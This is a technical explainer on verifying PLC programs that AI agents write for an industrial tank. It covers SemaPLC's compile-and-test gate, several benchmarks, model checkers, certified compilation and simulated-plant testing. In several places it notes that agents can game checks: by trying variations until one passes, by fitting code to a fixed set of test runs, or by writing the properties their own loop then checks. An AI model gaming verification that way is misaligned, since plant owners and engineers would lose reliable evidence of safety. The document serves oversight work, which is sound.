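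When a check fails, the agent can use the error message to repair the code, at most twice per check. The count carries over between versions, so the agent can't gain more attempts by rewriting the program. This limit keeps the agent from trying variations until one happens to pass.

In SemaPLC, any edit to the code cancels every earlier verdict. If the agent raises the delay of the tank's valve alarm from 10 seconds to 15, it must also repeat the test of the stop level, even though the two seem unrelated. Tu and colleagues chose this rule so that nobody has to rely on the agent's prediction of what an edit affects. If the agent uses up its repair attempts or its budget, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks.

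Before delivery, SemaPLC makes sure that the file has the same hash as the one that last compiled successfully. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes it. SemaPLC also makes sure that no addresses added for testing remain in the file, and that the log records the agent loading a program and forcing its inputs.

Forcing inputs requires extra code, so the agent still tests a separate copy, and only the session log links that copy to the delivered file. An owner could close this gap by having a script generate the test copy from the delivered file. The owner should also store hashes of the signal list, the libraries and the compiler settings, because a change in any of them can make the same source code behave differently.

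The gate can't make a weak check stronger. The agent itself decides whether the code passes the specification review, and it derives the expected test results from its own reading of the requirement. Siemens writes that its Eigen agent "validates its own work through multi-step reasoning and self-correction". A buyer should ask which of the agent's verdicts come from a compiler or a test run, since only those verdicts leave a record that other software can confirm.

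### What the checks added

Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC with seven language models. The first task set was the 117 single program blocks whose faulty properties PLC engineers had repaired. A block passed if a separate checking tool confirmed at least 80 percent of its properties. On average, 72.6 percent of SemaPLC's blocks passed, compared with 63.9 percent for Agents4PLC, the best of the three earlier systems, and 55.3 percent for the same models without SemaPLC's tools and instructions. The checking tool could neither confirm nor refute some properties, particularly in programs with timers, and the researchers counted these as failures.

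The second set had 65 plant sections, each of which had to work inside an existing project. The researchers ran the finished code alongside a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios, including normal operation and readings beyond the limits, and scored the share of outputs that matched. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for AutoPLC, the best earlier system.

SemaPLC's advantage was much smaller with the strongest model, GPT-5.5, where it scored 65.4 and Agents4PLC scored 63.6. The runs weren't repeated to measure how much such scores vary. All of SemaPLC's GPT-5.5 programs compiled, so compilation errors can't explain why it fell 34.6 points short of 100. An owner with a strong model may benefit more from the record of what SemaPLC checked than from the improvement in the code.

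With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers added the checks one at a time and recorded what happened to each comparison with the reference program. The figures are percentages:

| Result | No checks | Specification review added | Compilation added | Runtime test added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23.1 | 30.3 | 43.7 | 54.1 |
| Program did not build or run | 33.4 | 24.5 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
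| Required output missing | 41.3 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Wrong value in normal operation | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Wrong value past a limit | 1.2 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 17.3 |

Each check raised the share of correct results, but the complete process used almost four times as much text per task as generation without checks and made more than five times as many requests to the model. The researchers tried the checks in only one order, so the table doesn't show how much the runtime test would achieve without the other two.

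Wrong values became more common because more programs ran and could return a value. But the faults that remain are more dangerous. A program that doesn't compile never reaches the plant. A missing output, such as a valve command that no line sets or that nobody connected to the project, usually shows up the first time someone tries to use it. A wrong value in normal operation may appear within a day.

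A fault that produces a wrong value past a limit can stay hidden through years of normal operation, until a level gets too high or a sensor fails. Such faults made up 17.3 of the remaining 45.9 percentage points. The scenarios may have included more limit violations than normal runs, so the figures don't establish that this logic is harder for models.

### From assisted work to unattended release

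These scores can be good enough for engineers who use an agent as an assistant. Tu and colleagues report that PLC development in KUKA's internal projects took 45 percent less time on average. An engineer who receives an incomplete program with a list of failed checks can start by fixing those, and other people still commission the plant. If nobody reviews the work, the plant must not start with an incomplete program.

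The pass criterion would also have to change. The filling program has six properties, including the two that require the tank to fill. A program that satisfies five of them scores 83 percent and passes the 80 percent threshold, even if the sixth is the one that keeps P1 from running against a closed valve. Unattended release would require all six. The runtime score also excludes outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults, so a missing `ValveFault` wouldn't lower it. It requires exact agreement with the reference, so some of the differences it counts may be harmless.

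A plant also needs all its sections to work at once. SemaPLC with GPT-5.5 achieved an 82.1 percent pass rate on single blocks. If each of a plant's 20 sections had that chance of passing, and failures were independent, all 20 would pass in about 2 percent of plants. At 99 percent per section, a plant with 100 sections would have a 37 percent chance of passing them all. Faults that share a cause tend to occur together, which would improve these odds somewhat.

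When no human reviews a gate's decisions, the most important measure is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Chen and colleagues made an early estimate by running SemaPLC's published software, through an adapter and with GPT-4o, on their 301 tasks. The gate accepted 75 programs, of which six (8 percent) failed the scan-by-scan comparison. It also rejected 42 correct programs. Allowing a second repair fixed three programs and broke three others, which supports a strict limit on repairs.

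GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers capped each task at 12 calls to it. They don't regard the experiment as a full reproduction of SemaPLC. Only 46 percent of the resulting programs were correct, compared with 73 percent when GPT-4o wrote the code directly, so the setup evidently didn't suit the model. The 8 percent could be much lower with a better model. But to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one accepted program in 1,000 is wrong, a supplier would need about 3,000 accepted programs in a row without an error.

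Neither group tested GPT-6 Astra, which did best at questioning simulated clients about incomplete orders. Newer models will probably complete more of these tasks, and they may also produce fewer faults that get past the gate. It is hard to tell how many fewer from the results so far, because far more of GPT-5.5's programs compiled than GPT-4o's, but the share of compiled programs that failed was almost as high.

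## Proving properties of the control program

The six test steps for the filling program never set `ManualStart`, so they miss the maintenance line that lets P1 run against a closed valve. A model checker would find this fault. It turns the program into a mathematical model and searches the model for any run that violates a stated property. It needs no list of test inputs because it lets every input take any value in every scan. Given the pump interlock as the property, it would reach the case where `ManualStart` is true and V1 is closed, and report it as a counterexample. If it establishes that no run violates the property, it has proved the property for the model.

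### How the search covers every scan

Because the inputs don't change during a scan, each scan is a fixed calculation. It takes the values stored after the previous scan and the new inputs, and produces new stored values and outputs. The stored values are the program's state, which in the four-line filling program is a single bit, `Filling`.

*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) dates the most common search method, bounded model checking, to 1999. The tool writes out a chosen number of scans, *k*, as formulas that link the stored values of each scan to the next. It then adds the condition that the property fails in at least one of these scans. A solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas, searches for inputs that meet all these conditions. Any inputs it finds form a counterexample that an engineer or an agent can replay. If there are none, the property holds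 for the first *k* scans. With a scan time of 10 milliseconds, 1,000 scans cover only the first 10 seconds after start-up.

The tool can cover runs of any length by adding a proof by k-induction. It first checks the initial *k* scans as before. Then it starts from an arbitrary state, assumes that the property has held for *k* scans in a row, and checks whether it can fail in the next one. If it can't, the property holds in every scan.

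Because the inputs can take any value, the proof also covers signals the real plant would never send. A counterexample can therefore describe something impossible, such as a tank that goes from empty to full between two scans.

### A trip in three lines

Suppose the owner puts the XV1 trip in a safety PLC and lets an agent write the program. The trip should stay active until an operator resets it, so the program stores it in a latch. `HighHigh` is true when the liquid has reached 4.6 metres or the switch's cable is broken. `OpenCmd` is the normal request to open the valve.

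```
IF HighHigh THEN Latched := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Reset    THEN Latched := FALSE; END_IF;
OpenXV1 := OpenCmd AND NOT Latched;
```

The obvious property is G (HighHigh → ¬OpenXV1), meaning XV1 never opens while the level is too high. With one bit of state and three yes-or-no inputs, a scan has only 16 possible cases. The property fails in the two cases where all three inputs are true. In a single scan, the first line sets the latch, the second clears it and the third opens XV1. An operator who presses reset while the tank is still too full would let in more liquid.

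Swapping the first two lines removes this fault. A high level now sets the latch after any reset, so the property holds in all 16 cases. Since those cases include every possible starting state, checking a single scan proves the property for runs of any length.

The swapped program still has a fault that this property doesn't cover. If the reset button sticks, or an operator holds it down, the program clears the latch and XV1 reopens as soon as the level drops below 4.6 metres. The program should clear the latch only on a new press of the button, which it can detect with `R_TRIG`, a standard function block whose output is true for one scan when its input changes from false to true.

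```
ResetEdge(CLK := Reset);
IF ResetEdge.Q THEN Latched := FALSE; END_IF;
IF HighHigh    THEN Latched := TRUE;  END_IF;
OpenXV1 := OpenCmd AND NOT Latched;
```

With `OpenCmd` true throughout, XV1 behaves as follows:

| Scan | Level | Reset button | Original order | Swapped lines | Edge detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At 4.6 m | Pressed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| 2 | Below 4.6 m | Still held | Open | Open | Closed |
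| 3 | Below 4.6 m | Released | Open | Open | Closed |
| 4 | Below 4.6 m | Pressed again | Open | Open | Open |

The property needs restating too. After a high level, XV1 must stay closed until somebody presses reset afresh with the level back below 4.6 metres. Two extra lines, which exist only in the model, keep track of whether the plant still needs that reset:

```
NeedReset := HighHigh OR (NeedReset AND NOT (Reset AND NOT LastReset));
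LastReset := Reset;
```

The new property is G (NeedReset → ¬OpenXV1). It implies the old one, because a high level always makes `NeedReset` true. A search over two scans finds the fault in the swapped program, and the program with edge detection satisfies the property.

Plain k-induction can't prove that last result. Its second step may start from an impossible state in which `NeedReset` is true but `Latched` is false. While `OpenCmd` stays false, XV1 remains closed and the property holds in every scan. When `OpenCmd` turns true, XV1 opens and the step fails. A larger *k* doesn't help, because `OpenCmd` can stay false for longer. The tool therefore returns "unknown" for a correct program. An engineer or an agent can supply the facts that `Latched` is true whenever `NeedReset` is, and that `LastReset` matches the edge detector's own memory. The tool then proves all three statements together.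 A checker that works out which states the program can reach doesn't have this problem. The program and the extra lines store four bits, and only four of the 16 combinations can occur.

Even this proof doesn't cover power failures, because the model never restarts. If the safety PLC loses power after a trip, `Latched` normally restarts as false, and XV1 can open without a reset. The programmer can make the controller retain `Latched`, but the edge detector's memory also restarts as false, so a button stuck down counts as a new press. The model must include restarts to expose either fault.

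### PLCverif and ESBMC-PLC+

CERN has used its checker, PLCverif, in production since 2019. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report in *ESBMC-PLC+* that PLCverif found faults in a safety program for the SPS accelerator after the program had passed manual review. PLCverif translates a program and passes it to one of three verification engines. The default, CBMC, checks runs only up to a set length. nuXmv can prove properties for runs of any length, and Theta is used mainly for experimental comparison.

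Dantas and two co-authors built the prototype ESBMC-PLC+ as a successor to PLCverif, so their comparison of the two tools is not independent. ESBMC-PLC+ uses k-induction and lets users choose from five kinds of property, such as "these two outputs are never on together" or "this response follows within N scans", without knowing temporal logic. PLCverif supports full temporal logic, including statements that something must eventually happen.

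| | PLCverif | ESBMC-PLC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Structured Text | Siemens's dialect | Standard version, through the MATIEC compiler |
| Ladder Diagram | No | Yes |
| Function Block Diagram | Exported from TIA Portal | No |
| Sequential Function Chart | No | No |
| Proof for runs of any length | Yes, with nuXmv | Yes, by induction |

Siemens's Eigen agent writes both the Siemens dialect and Ladder, so PLCverif could read only part of its output.

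The two approaches also differ greatly in speed when a program contains timers. In the mode that Dantas and colleagues tested first, nuXmv must represent every reachable state, and each timer can hold 32,768 values. It took about 86 seconds on programs with two timer variables, while ESBMC-PLC+ took at most 0.2 seconds. With eight timer variables, nuXmv did not finish within the two-minute limit, and ESBMC-PLC+ still took under 0.2 seconds. On a tank program without timers, both took about 0.05 seconds.

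ESBMC-PLC+ gave the expected answer on all 18 test programs, but only one of them was in Structured Text. That program runs motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts motor B. The first property required that the two motors never run together, and the tool proved it. The second required that B never run without A. The tool found a violation in 118 milliseconds, which Dantas and colleagues describe as a real safety defect that lasts for one scan. But the two properties together forbid B from ever running, so every program that does the intended job violates one of them. An agent that kept repairing the code until both properties held would produce a program that never starts motor B. The counterexample is also only two scans long. The program sets its timer to two seconds, which is 200 scans at the tool's default scan time, so the model apparently lets the timer finish too early.

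A larger test followed in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026). The suite has 50 tasks with 83 program variants, 34 of which contain a known violation, including loops that hang the controller. The checker, a build of ESBMC version 8.4, accepted 45 variants as input and gave the expected answer on 43. It returned "unknown" for the other two, which were correct programs with edge detectors, like the XV1 trip. nuXmv proved both. The two tools also agreed on all 24 variants of simple interlocks. Because they search in unrelated ways, their agreement is good evidence that the results are correct for that class of program.

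The remaining 38 variants didn't run. This version of ESBMC reads only PLCopen XML, a file format for exchanging PLC programs, so it rejected all ten Structured Text tasks. An owner who wants to check the tank's code this way needs the version that uses MATIEC.

### Programs with timers

Timers are where current checkers fail most often. Tu and colleagues ran PLCverif with nuXmv on a pool of 1,293 programs that SemaPLC had delivered and counted how often it reached a definite answer:

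| Programs | Number | Properties | Proved or refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers or real numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 75.7% |
| With real numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 87.0% |
| With on-delay timers | 32 | 174 | 0% |

Most of the 174 inconclusive results came from constructs the checker doesn't support and from failed translations. They don't mean the programs were wrong. But the tank's valve alarm needs an on-delay timer to wait 10 seconds for V1, so an owner using this toolchain probably couldn't prove it correct. Only 32 programs in the pool had such timers, probably a much smaller share than in a real plant.

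ESBMC-PLC+ avoids part of the problem by counting scans instead of time. With 10-millisecond scans, the 10-second alarm becomes a count of 1,000. The proof then depends on the scan time, because 1,000 scans of 12 milliseconds take 12 seconds. A bounded search also has to write out more than 1,000 scans before the alarm can come on. Engineers could shorten the count to three, but the search would then check only the logic around the timer, not the 10-second delay.

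The translation of a timer can also be wrong. To test for this, *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) defines exactly what each Ladder element does in a scan, using executable rules. The researchers compared their timers and counters with the code that OpenPLC, an open-source controller, runs. The comparison exposed mistakes in the first version of their rules, whose timers finished one scan too early. After they corrected these mistakes, the rules matched OpenPLC's code in every scan of the test sequences.

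They then compared the rules with ESBMC's results on 13 programs. The two agreed on ten, and all three disagreements came from errors in how ESBMC handled timers. In the most serious case, a timer keeps a staircase light on after people have left, which violates the program's stated property. ESBMC skipped the part of the diagram with the timer, so the light never came on in its model and it reported the program as safe. For a traffic light, ESBMC let four timers finish in any combination and wrongly reported that two conflicting green lights could come on together, which the real timers prevent.

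The second error also casts some doubt on the speed comparison with nuXmv, because one of the test programs was a traffic light of this kind. Part of ESBMC's advantage may come from a looser model of the timers.

A skipped timer would be especially hard to notice on the tank. If the line that opens XV1 depended on the timer, XV1 would never open in the model, and every property that forbids opening it would hold. The owner can guard against this by also having the tool search for a run in which XV1 opens. If the tool can't find one, the owner can't rely on its proofs about XV1. A second checker that translates the program separately gives further protection.

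### From the model to the controller

A property proved from the program's text can fail on the controller because the hardware does arithmetic differently than the proof assumes. Many checkers assume integers have no upper limit, but small controllers often use 16-bit numbers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. A result above the maximum usually wraps around and becomes negative.

Suppose a small controller reads the tank's level as a number from 0 when empty to 1,023 when full, and the agent converts it to centimetres:

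```
LevelCm := Raw * 40 / 82;
```

At a reading of 819, the product is 32,760 and the computed level is 399 centimetres. At 820, just above 4 metres, the product should be 32,800, but in 16 bits it overflows to −32,736 and the computed level drops to −399 centimetres. The program never computes the 400 centimetres at which it should stop, and instead starts filling again as if the tank were empty. A checker that treats integers as unbounded would still prove that filling stops at 4 metres.

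Setting the checker to 16 bits isn't enough. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, did this for 123 programs from other developers and got overflow warnings for 54 of them (44 percent). All 54 were false alarms, because the search had used readings such as −32,764, which no sensor input on these boards can produce. The warnings disappeared when the researchers limited each input to its converter's range, which they took from the input's address and the board's specification. They found no real overflow faults in the 123 programs, only in examples they had written themselves, so this kind of fault may be rare.

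Limits placed on the model's inputs need to be justified as carefully as the properties. If someone restricted LT1's current to the normal 4 to 20 milliamps, the tank's sensor-failure property would hold for any program, because the model would no longer include the case of a broken cable.

The compiler also sits between the proved program and the controller, and can change what the program does. The nuclear industry has gone furthest in guarding against this. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome, a French reactor company, produces software for systems that shut reactors down. Engineers draw function block diagrams from a library of more than 100 qualified block types, and a generator turns the diagrams into C code. A separate program checks that the code contains the same blocks, settings and connections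 as the diagrams, and that each block runs before the blocks that need its result in the same cycle. The checking program shares no source code with the generator, so that one hidden fault can't affect both.

CompCert then compiles the C code. It has a computer-checked proof that its transformations preserve the program's meaning. The proof does not cover some parts of the compiler, including the code that expands instructions for copying blocks of memory. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of that code with a proved version, which Framatome has not yet added to its product. The proof also does not cover the linker, which assembles the final program file. Other nuclear users of CompCert check the linker's output with another tool.

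Engineers usually run model checking and simulations on the diagrams, so the results apply to the reactor only if the controller behaves as the diagrams specify. The certified chain provides the evidence that it does. Berard and Kreckel still expect full testing of the finished system to be necessary.

An engineering agent could draw the diagrams in such a chain but couldn't alter anything afterwards, because the later steps allow no intervention. If it entered a trip height of 5.6 metres, the chain would carry that value unchanged into the controller. An owner with an ordinary PLC compiler has to run the compiled program to look for differences.

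### Agents that prove their own code

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, January 2024) presented an early system that connected a language model to a model checker. The language model wrote Structured Text, and a grammar checker, a compiler and the model checker returned errors for it to repair, while a user guided the process. The success rate rose from 47 to 72 percent, and experts' ratings of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. However, the language model also wrote the model that the checker searched, so the proof covered a design that the Structured Text might not match.

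*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2024) closed that gap by having PLCverif translate and check the code itself. Several agents divided up the planning, coding, checking and repair. On 23 tasks, the best configuration passed 50 percent of the easy ones and 28.6 percent of the medium ones. LLM4PLC, run without a user's help, passed at most 12.5 percent of the easy ones. With so few tasks, one more success would have changed these rates noticeably.

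Tu and colleagues later included both systems in their comparison on the 117 repaired tasks, with PLCverif as the judge. These are the shares of programs that passed:

| System | Model checker in its loop | Average of seven models | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Yes | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | No | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | Yes | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | No | 72.6% | 82.1% |

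A model checker inside the loop brought no visible advantage, even though a model checker also judged the results. The systems differ in other ways that could hide its effect. It did add time, since Agents4PLC took about 454 seconds per task and SemaPLC took 71. Agents4PLC also writes the properties that its own loop checks. The same weakness was behind the gripper that never opened in the tests by Kim and colleagues. An owner may gain more by running the checker on the finished program, with properties that the agent didn't write.

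Good properties are hard to choose, and existing sets miss many faults. Dantas and colleagues planted faults in two of their benchmark programs, and the properties supplied with the benchmarks caught only 11 of the 40 faults that changed what the program did, or 27 percent. In a second set of programs, they wrote each property to observe the element under test, but the properties still caught only 32 of 73 faults, or 44 percent. The first property for XV1 had the same weakness, since it held in every scan of the swapped program even though a stuck reset button reopened the valve.

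## Testing the program against a simulated plant

Forced inputs and model checking both leave out the plant's response. In a real tank, LT1's current rises because the pump is running, and V1's switch turns true because the program opened the valve. Virtual commissioning simulates these responses before the plant exists. Engineers connect the controller to a plant model, which simulates how the equipment and material respond to the controller's outputs, and run the two together. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as well established in manufacturing but laborious, because experts have to build the model and match its parts to the PLC's signals by hand.

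### The loop between program and tank

Engineers usually start with a simulated controller on an ordinary computer. After each scan, the model works out what the plant does with the program's outputs until the next one. For the tank, the core of the model is a single calculation:

new level = old level + scan time × (inflow − outflow) ÷ tank area

Liquid flows in only while P1 runs and V1 is open. If P1 delivers 10 litres a second into a tank with an area of 5 square metres, and nothing flows out, the level rises by 2 millimetres a second, or 0.02 millimetres in a 10-millisecond scan. The model converts the new level into LT1's current, which is 4 + 16 × level ÷ 5 milliamps, and the program reads that current in the next scan.

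V1 also needs a model, and how much detail it needs depends on the faults it is meant to expose. Suppose V1 takes 8 seconds to open and its switch turns true at the end. If the model opened it instantly, a program without the pump interlock would pass every test, because P1 could never run against a closed valve.

A fill from 1.5 to 4 metres takes at least 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes. The simulated controller's timers run on simulated time, so a computer can simulate the fill much faster. For example, Rockwell's Logix Echo simulates the controller and its Emulate3D simulates the equipment. Rockwell's Conductor platform will link these two programs, along with others.

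In the next stage, engineers load the program into the real controller. A test computer runs the plant model, supplies the signals the sensors would send and reads the commands meant for the valves and motors. This hardware-in-the-loop test covers the supplier's compiler and the controller's arithmetic, actual scan time and behaviour after a power cut. It would expose the 16-bit overflow that makes the computed level drop to −399 centimetres, which a simulated controller using wider integers could hide. But the real controller only runs in real time, so every simulated fill takes the full 21 minutes.

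### Why the right order of commands is not enough

Kim and colleagues use an example to show why testing needs a plant model. A program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift rises empty and leaves the workpiece behind, even though a recording would show the right commands in the right order.

In one of their tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. A program that waits 0.15 seconds would work in some runs and fail in others, even though the gripper always closes within its specified range. The program should wait for the sensor that confirms the grip. Likewise, a tank program that started P1 ten seconds after opening V1 would work until a cold morning when V1 took 14 seconds to open.

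PLCWorld, an October 2026 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, runs each generated program in a loop with a simulated plant. They wrote its 100 tasks from 2,201 project files, signal lists, drawings and other documents from real equipment. Half the tasks involve positioning devices, and the other half involve moving workpieces. An easy task involves one basic function, a medium task combines several functions within one job, and a hard task has independent jobs that share equipment. Each task comes with several sets of conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs.

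The benchmark scores completion and safety separately, so a program can complete its task and still commit a safety violation. It completes the task if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline and the required events happen in the right order. It commits a safety violation if it breaks a stated constraint at any time, for example by moving a device into a prohibited area, even if the plant then recovers.

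Six language models each wrote three programs per task. The table gives their success rates as percentages. The last column gives the percentage of cases that failed or broke a safety constraint even though the program had passed a check of its format and signal interface.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Failed or unsafe after passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 24.5 | 62.7 | 37.3 |
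| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5 | 82.6 | 13.7 | 61.2 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9 | 68.7 | 19.2 | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 3.1 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 87.7 |

GPT-5.5's programs passed the check in 1,393 of 1,419 cases. Of these, 289 failed the task without an observed safety violation, 215 failed and also broke a safety constraint, and 16 completed the task but broke a safety constraint. Checking only the finished workpiece would have missed the violations in those 16. Doubling the final deadline raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, which means few of the programs failed just because they were slow.

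Kim and colleagues also adapted four systems that generate and check code (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC) and ran each once per task with GPT-5.5. Their success rates ranged from 52.9 to 63.0 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for one round of programs that GPT-5.5 wrote directly. Any of these differences could be due to chance. SemaPLC's own checks passed 89 of its 100 programs, but those 89 succeeded in only 58 percent of their cases and broke a safety constraint in 20 percent. The checks ran without the simulated plant, so they could not detect that a lift had risen empty.

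An agent with access to the simulator might do much better. In the direct tests, each model had one attempt, with no tools or feedback. The four systems could revise their code but weren't given the plant's response. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5, including GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues published later in October has no plant model, so it can't be used to update these scores.

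Shared equipment may not be the only reason scores drop on hard tasks, since hard positioning tasks also have 128 signals on average, compared with about nine in the easy ones. The plant model is simplified, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared it with measurements from real machines. It has no contact forces, so a workpiece never slips out of a closed gripper. Scores would probably be lower on equipment where workpieces can slip, unless the task description covered slipping.

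### How many clean runs are enough

If a program fails in a randomly chosen run with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this probability is below 5 percent, *n* clean runs are strong evidence that the true failure probability is lower than *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 473 clean runs, the owner can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the program fails in less than about 0.6 percent of runs. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs with the same confidence, the owner needs about 30,000 clean runs.

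The tank's hazard analysis is based on the assumption that the filling system will need the trip no more than 0.0876 times a year. With 52 fills a year, a suitable target is therefore that no more than about one fill in 594 needs the trip.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean fills needed | Time on a real controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percent | 473 | 7 days |
| 1 in 594 | 1,780 | 26 days |
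| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 434 days |

The target also has to cover hardware failures, such as a worn valve. If the owner allows the program only a tenth of the target, the number of fills rises to about 17,800. Most of these fills would have to use the simulated controller, with a smaller number on the real one to show that the two behave alike.

At 99 percent confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6, so a claim of one in 10,000 takes 46,000 runs. That is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives for its own example at the same confidence. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), IEC 61508 recommends this kind of statistical testing because it directly estimates the probability of failure on demand.

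The calculation is valid only if each situation is as likely in the test as in the plant. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls the distribution of situations in use the operational profile. For the tank, it would cover the starting level, the rate at which the downstream process draws liquid, the temperature and V1's opening time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often have a different distribution. PLCWorld's conditions are not random samples either, and its 473 pairs belong to 100 different tasks. Even if the conditions were random, a program that passed five of them could still fail in up to 45 percent of runs.

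The runs must also test one unchanged program. If fill 20,000 fails and the agent repairs the code, the count starts again from zero. The acceptance runs should be newly drawn, because an agent that repaired its code against a fixed set of runs may have fitted the code to that set. Some test sequences should continue for many fills without a reset, because shorter ones can't reach faults that build up slowly, such as a fill counter that overflows after 32,767 fills.

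### Faults to test on purpose

Most random runs simulate ordinary days. Suppose LT1 freezes once in 20 years, or in one of 1,040 fills, and V1's switch sticks equally often. If the two faults are independent, they coincide in about one fill in a million, and 30,000 random runs would have less than a 3 percent chance of including even one such fill. Testers therefore also have to choose faults from the hazard analysis and put them into the plant model.

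| Fault in the model | What the simulated tank does | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| LT1 freezes at 3 metres during a fill | The level rises to 4.6 metres | Whether the trip closes XV1 and stops P1 |
| V1 takes 14 seconds to open | The switch confirms late | P1 waits, but the 10-second alarm comes on |
| V1's switch sticks at "open" | V1 closes after the fill, but its signal stays true | P1 starts the next fill against a closed valve |
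| Power fails at 2.5 metres and returns | The program restarts with `Filling` false | Filling resumes only when the level falls to 1.5 metres |
| The downstream process draws more than P1 delivers | The level keeps falling during the fill | The program raises no alarm |

With the switch stuck, the program satisfies the pump interlock in every scan, because P1 runs only while `V1IsOpen` is true. The plant model also contains V1's actual position, so a tester can see the pump running against a closed valve for the 8 seconds V1 takes to open. The remedy is to add a requirement that the program check that `V1IsOpen` is false before each fill and raise an alarm if it is not.

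Testers should try each fault under several conditions. Kim and colleagues ran their 542 deliberately wrong programs a total of 739 times, and in 16 of those runs the conditions didn't reveal the planted fault. LT1, for instance, does no harm if its reading freezes at 4.1 metres, because the program then stops filling.

These tests should be recorded separately from the random runs. Passing all five does not show how often the tank will fail, because the testers chose the cases. But a single failure can be enough to reject the program, however many ordinary fills it has completed.

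### When an agent builds the plant model

Building the model has been much of the cost of virtual commissioning, and agents can now do some of that work. Diekmann and colleagues, from Siemens and two German universities, extracted the PLC program and the 3D machine model of a laboratory production line into a shared database. GPT-4o agents then answered questions about the line, generated simulated sensors and actuators, and matched PLC signals to parts of the machine.

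The researchers ran 16 requests ten times each, and the system scored 94.8 percent overall. All 30 scripts for new components ran without correction, and the first suggestion for each signal match was always right. The system did worst when asked to rank all variables by use, which overloaded the database in four of ten attempts. It can generate only components for which it has a template, and the researchers still require expert validation as a final step.

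They tested whether each script ran and created the right component, which doesn't show whether the simulated cylinder moves at the speed of the real one. The system also relies on the names in the PLC project, so a misleading name could affect both the model and the program. *SimuAgent* (2026) presents a related tool, an agent that builds models in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, and checks them for errors before a full run. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) demonstrates agents that choose simulation parameters, but finds that they depend on precise digital descriptions of the plant.

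A simulation can run normally and still give wrong answers. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had agents build simulations of production lines, with events such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. These simulations predict output and waiting times and don't test PLC code, but they show what kind of mistakes agents make. Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts. Across all the main experiments, which used two language models, 30 of 243 attempts produced a simulation that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

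An automatic check that each model could be built and run caught none of the 30 wrong models. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models, this check caught only four, while comparison with reference models caught 32. Eight further checks, such as whether the number of parts entering equalled the number leaving plus the number still inside, flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but also 21 of 207 correct ones.

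The other mistakes were consistent misreadings of the task. One task stated that demand had doubled and supplied a model that already included the increase. The agents doubled it again in all nine attempts, with both language models, and none asked a question. Comparing the nine resulting models with each other would not have revealed the mistake, because all nine contained it.

The same thing can happen with the tank if one agent writes both the program and the plant model from the signal list that wrongly gives LT1's range as 0 to 4 metres. When the simulated liquid reaches 4 metres, the model sends 20 milliamps. The program converts that to 4 metres and stops filling, so the test passes. All 30,000 random fills would pass too, because the mistake in the model cancels the mistake in the program. But the real transmitter sends 20 milliamps only at 5 metres, when the tank is full to the brim.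 PLCWorld's plant model didn't contain the agent's misreading, so PLCWorld caught the gripper program that waited for the wrong signal.

Separately built models can expose such mistakes if they draw on different information. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had three agents each program a model of a welding workshop from the published literature, using a written description and without seeing the others' work. In all three models, each product took about 6 percent longer than in the original model, which experts had built. The discrepancy led the researchers to an error in the expert model, which kept the wrong crane busy while workers fitted parts. After they corrected the expert model and the description, nine agent-built models agreed with the expert model to within 0.4 percent. Each of the first three cost about $2 and took 14 minutes, so an owner could afford a second model. But nobody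 checked any of the models against a working workshop.

### Checking the model against equipment data

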